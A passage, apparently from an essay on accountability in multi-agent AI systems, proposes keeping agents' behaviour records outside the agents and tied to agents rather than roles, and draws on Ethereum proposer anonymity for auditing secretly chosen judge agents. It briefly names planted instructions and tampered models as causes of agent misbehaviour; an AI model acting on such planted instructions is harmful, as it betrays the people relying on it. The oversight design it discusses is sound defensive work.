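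Roles can move without erasing these records if the records belong to agents rather than roles. If agent 6 coordinates rounds 12 to 14, the log should still show this when agent 3 takes over. The group should also keep the log outside the agents, so that wiping an agent's memory doesn't wipe its record. If a planted instruction caused an agent's bad behavior, the agent may deserve its trust back after a reset. If the cause was a tampered model, the bad record should count against every agent that runs on that model.

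Secret draws limit how the other agents can use such records. Stouka and McMenamin conclude that if proposers on Ethereum stay anonymous until they publish a block, users can't easily avoid those with a bad reputation. But the block reveals who the proposer was, and the system can then take its deposit or bar it from making more promises. The shop team could record a secretly drawn judge's name with its verdict, so that an auditor can later trace a bad decision to the agent that made it.
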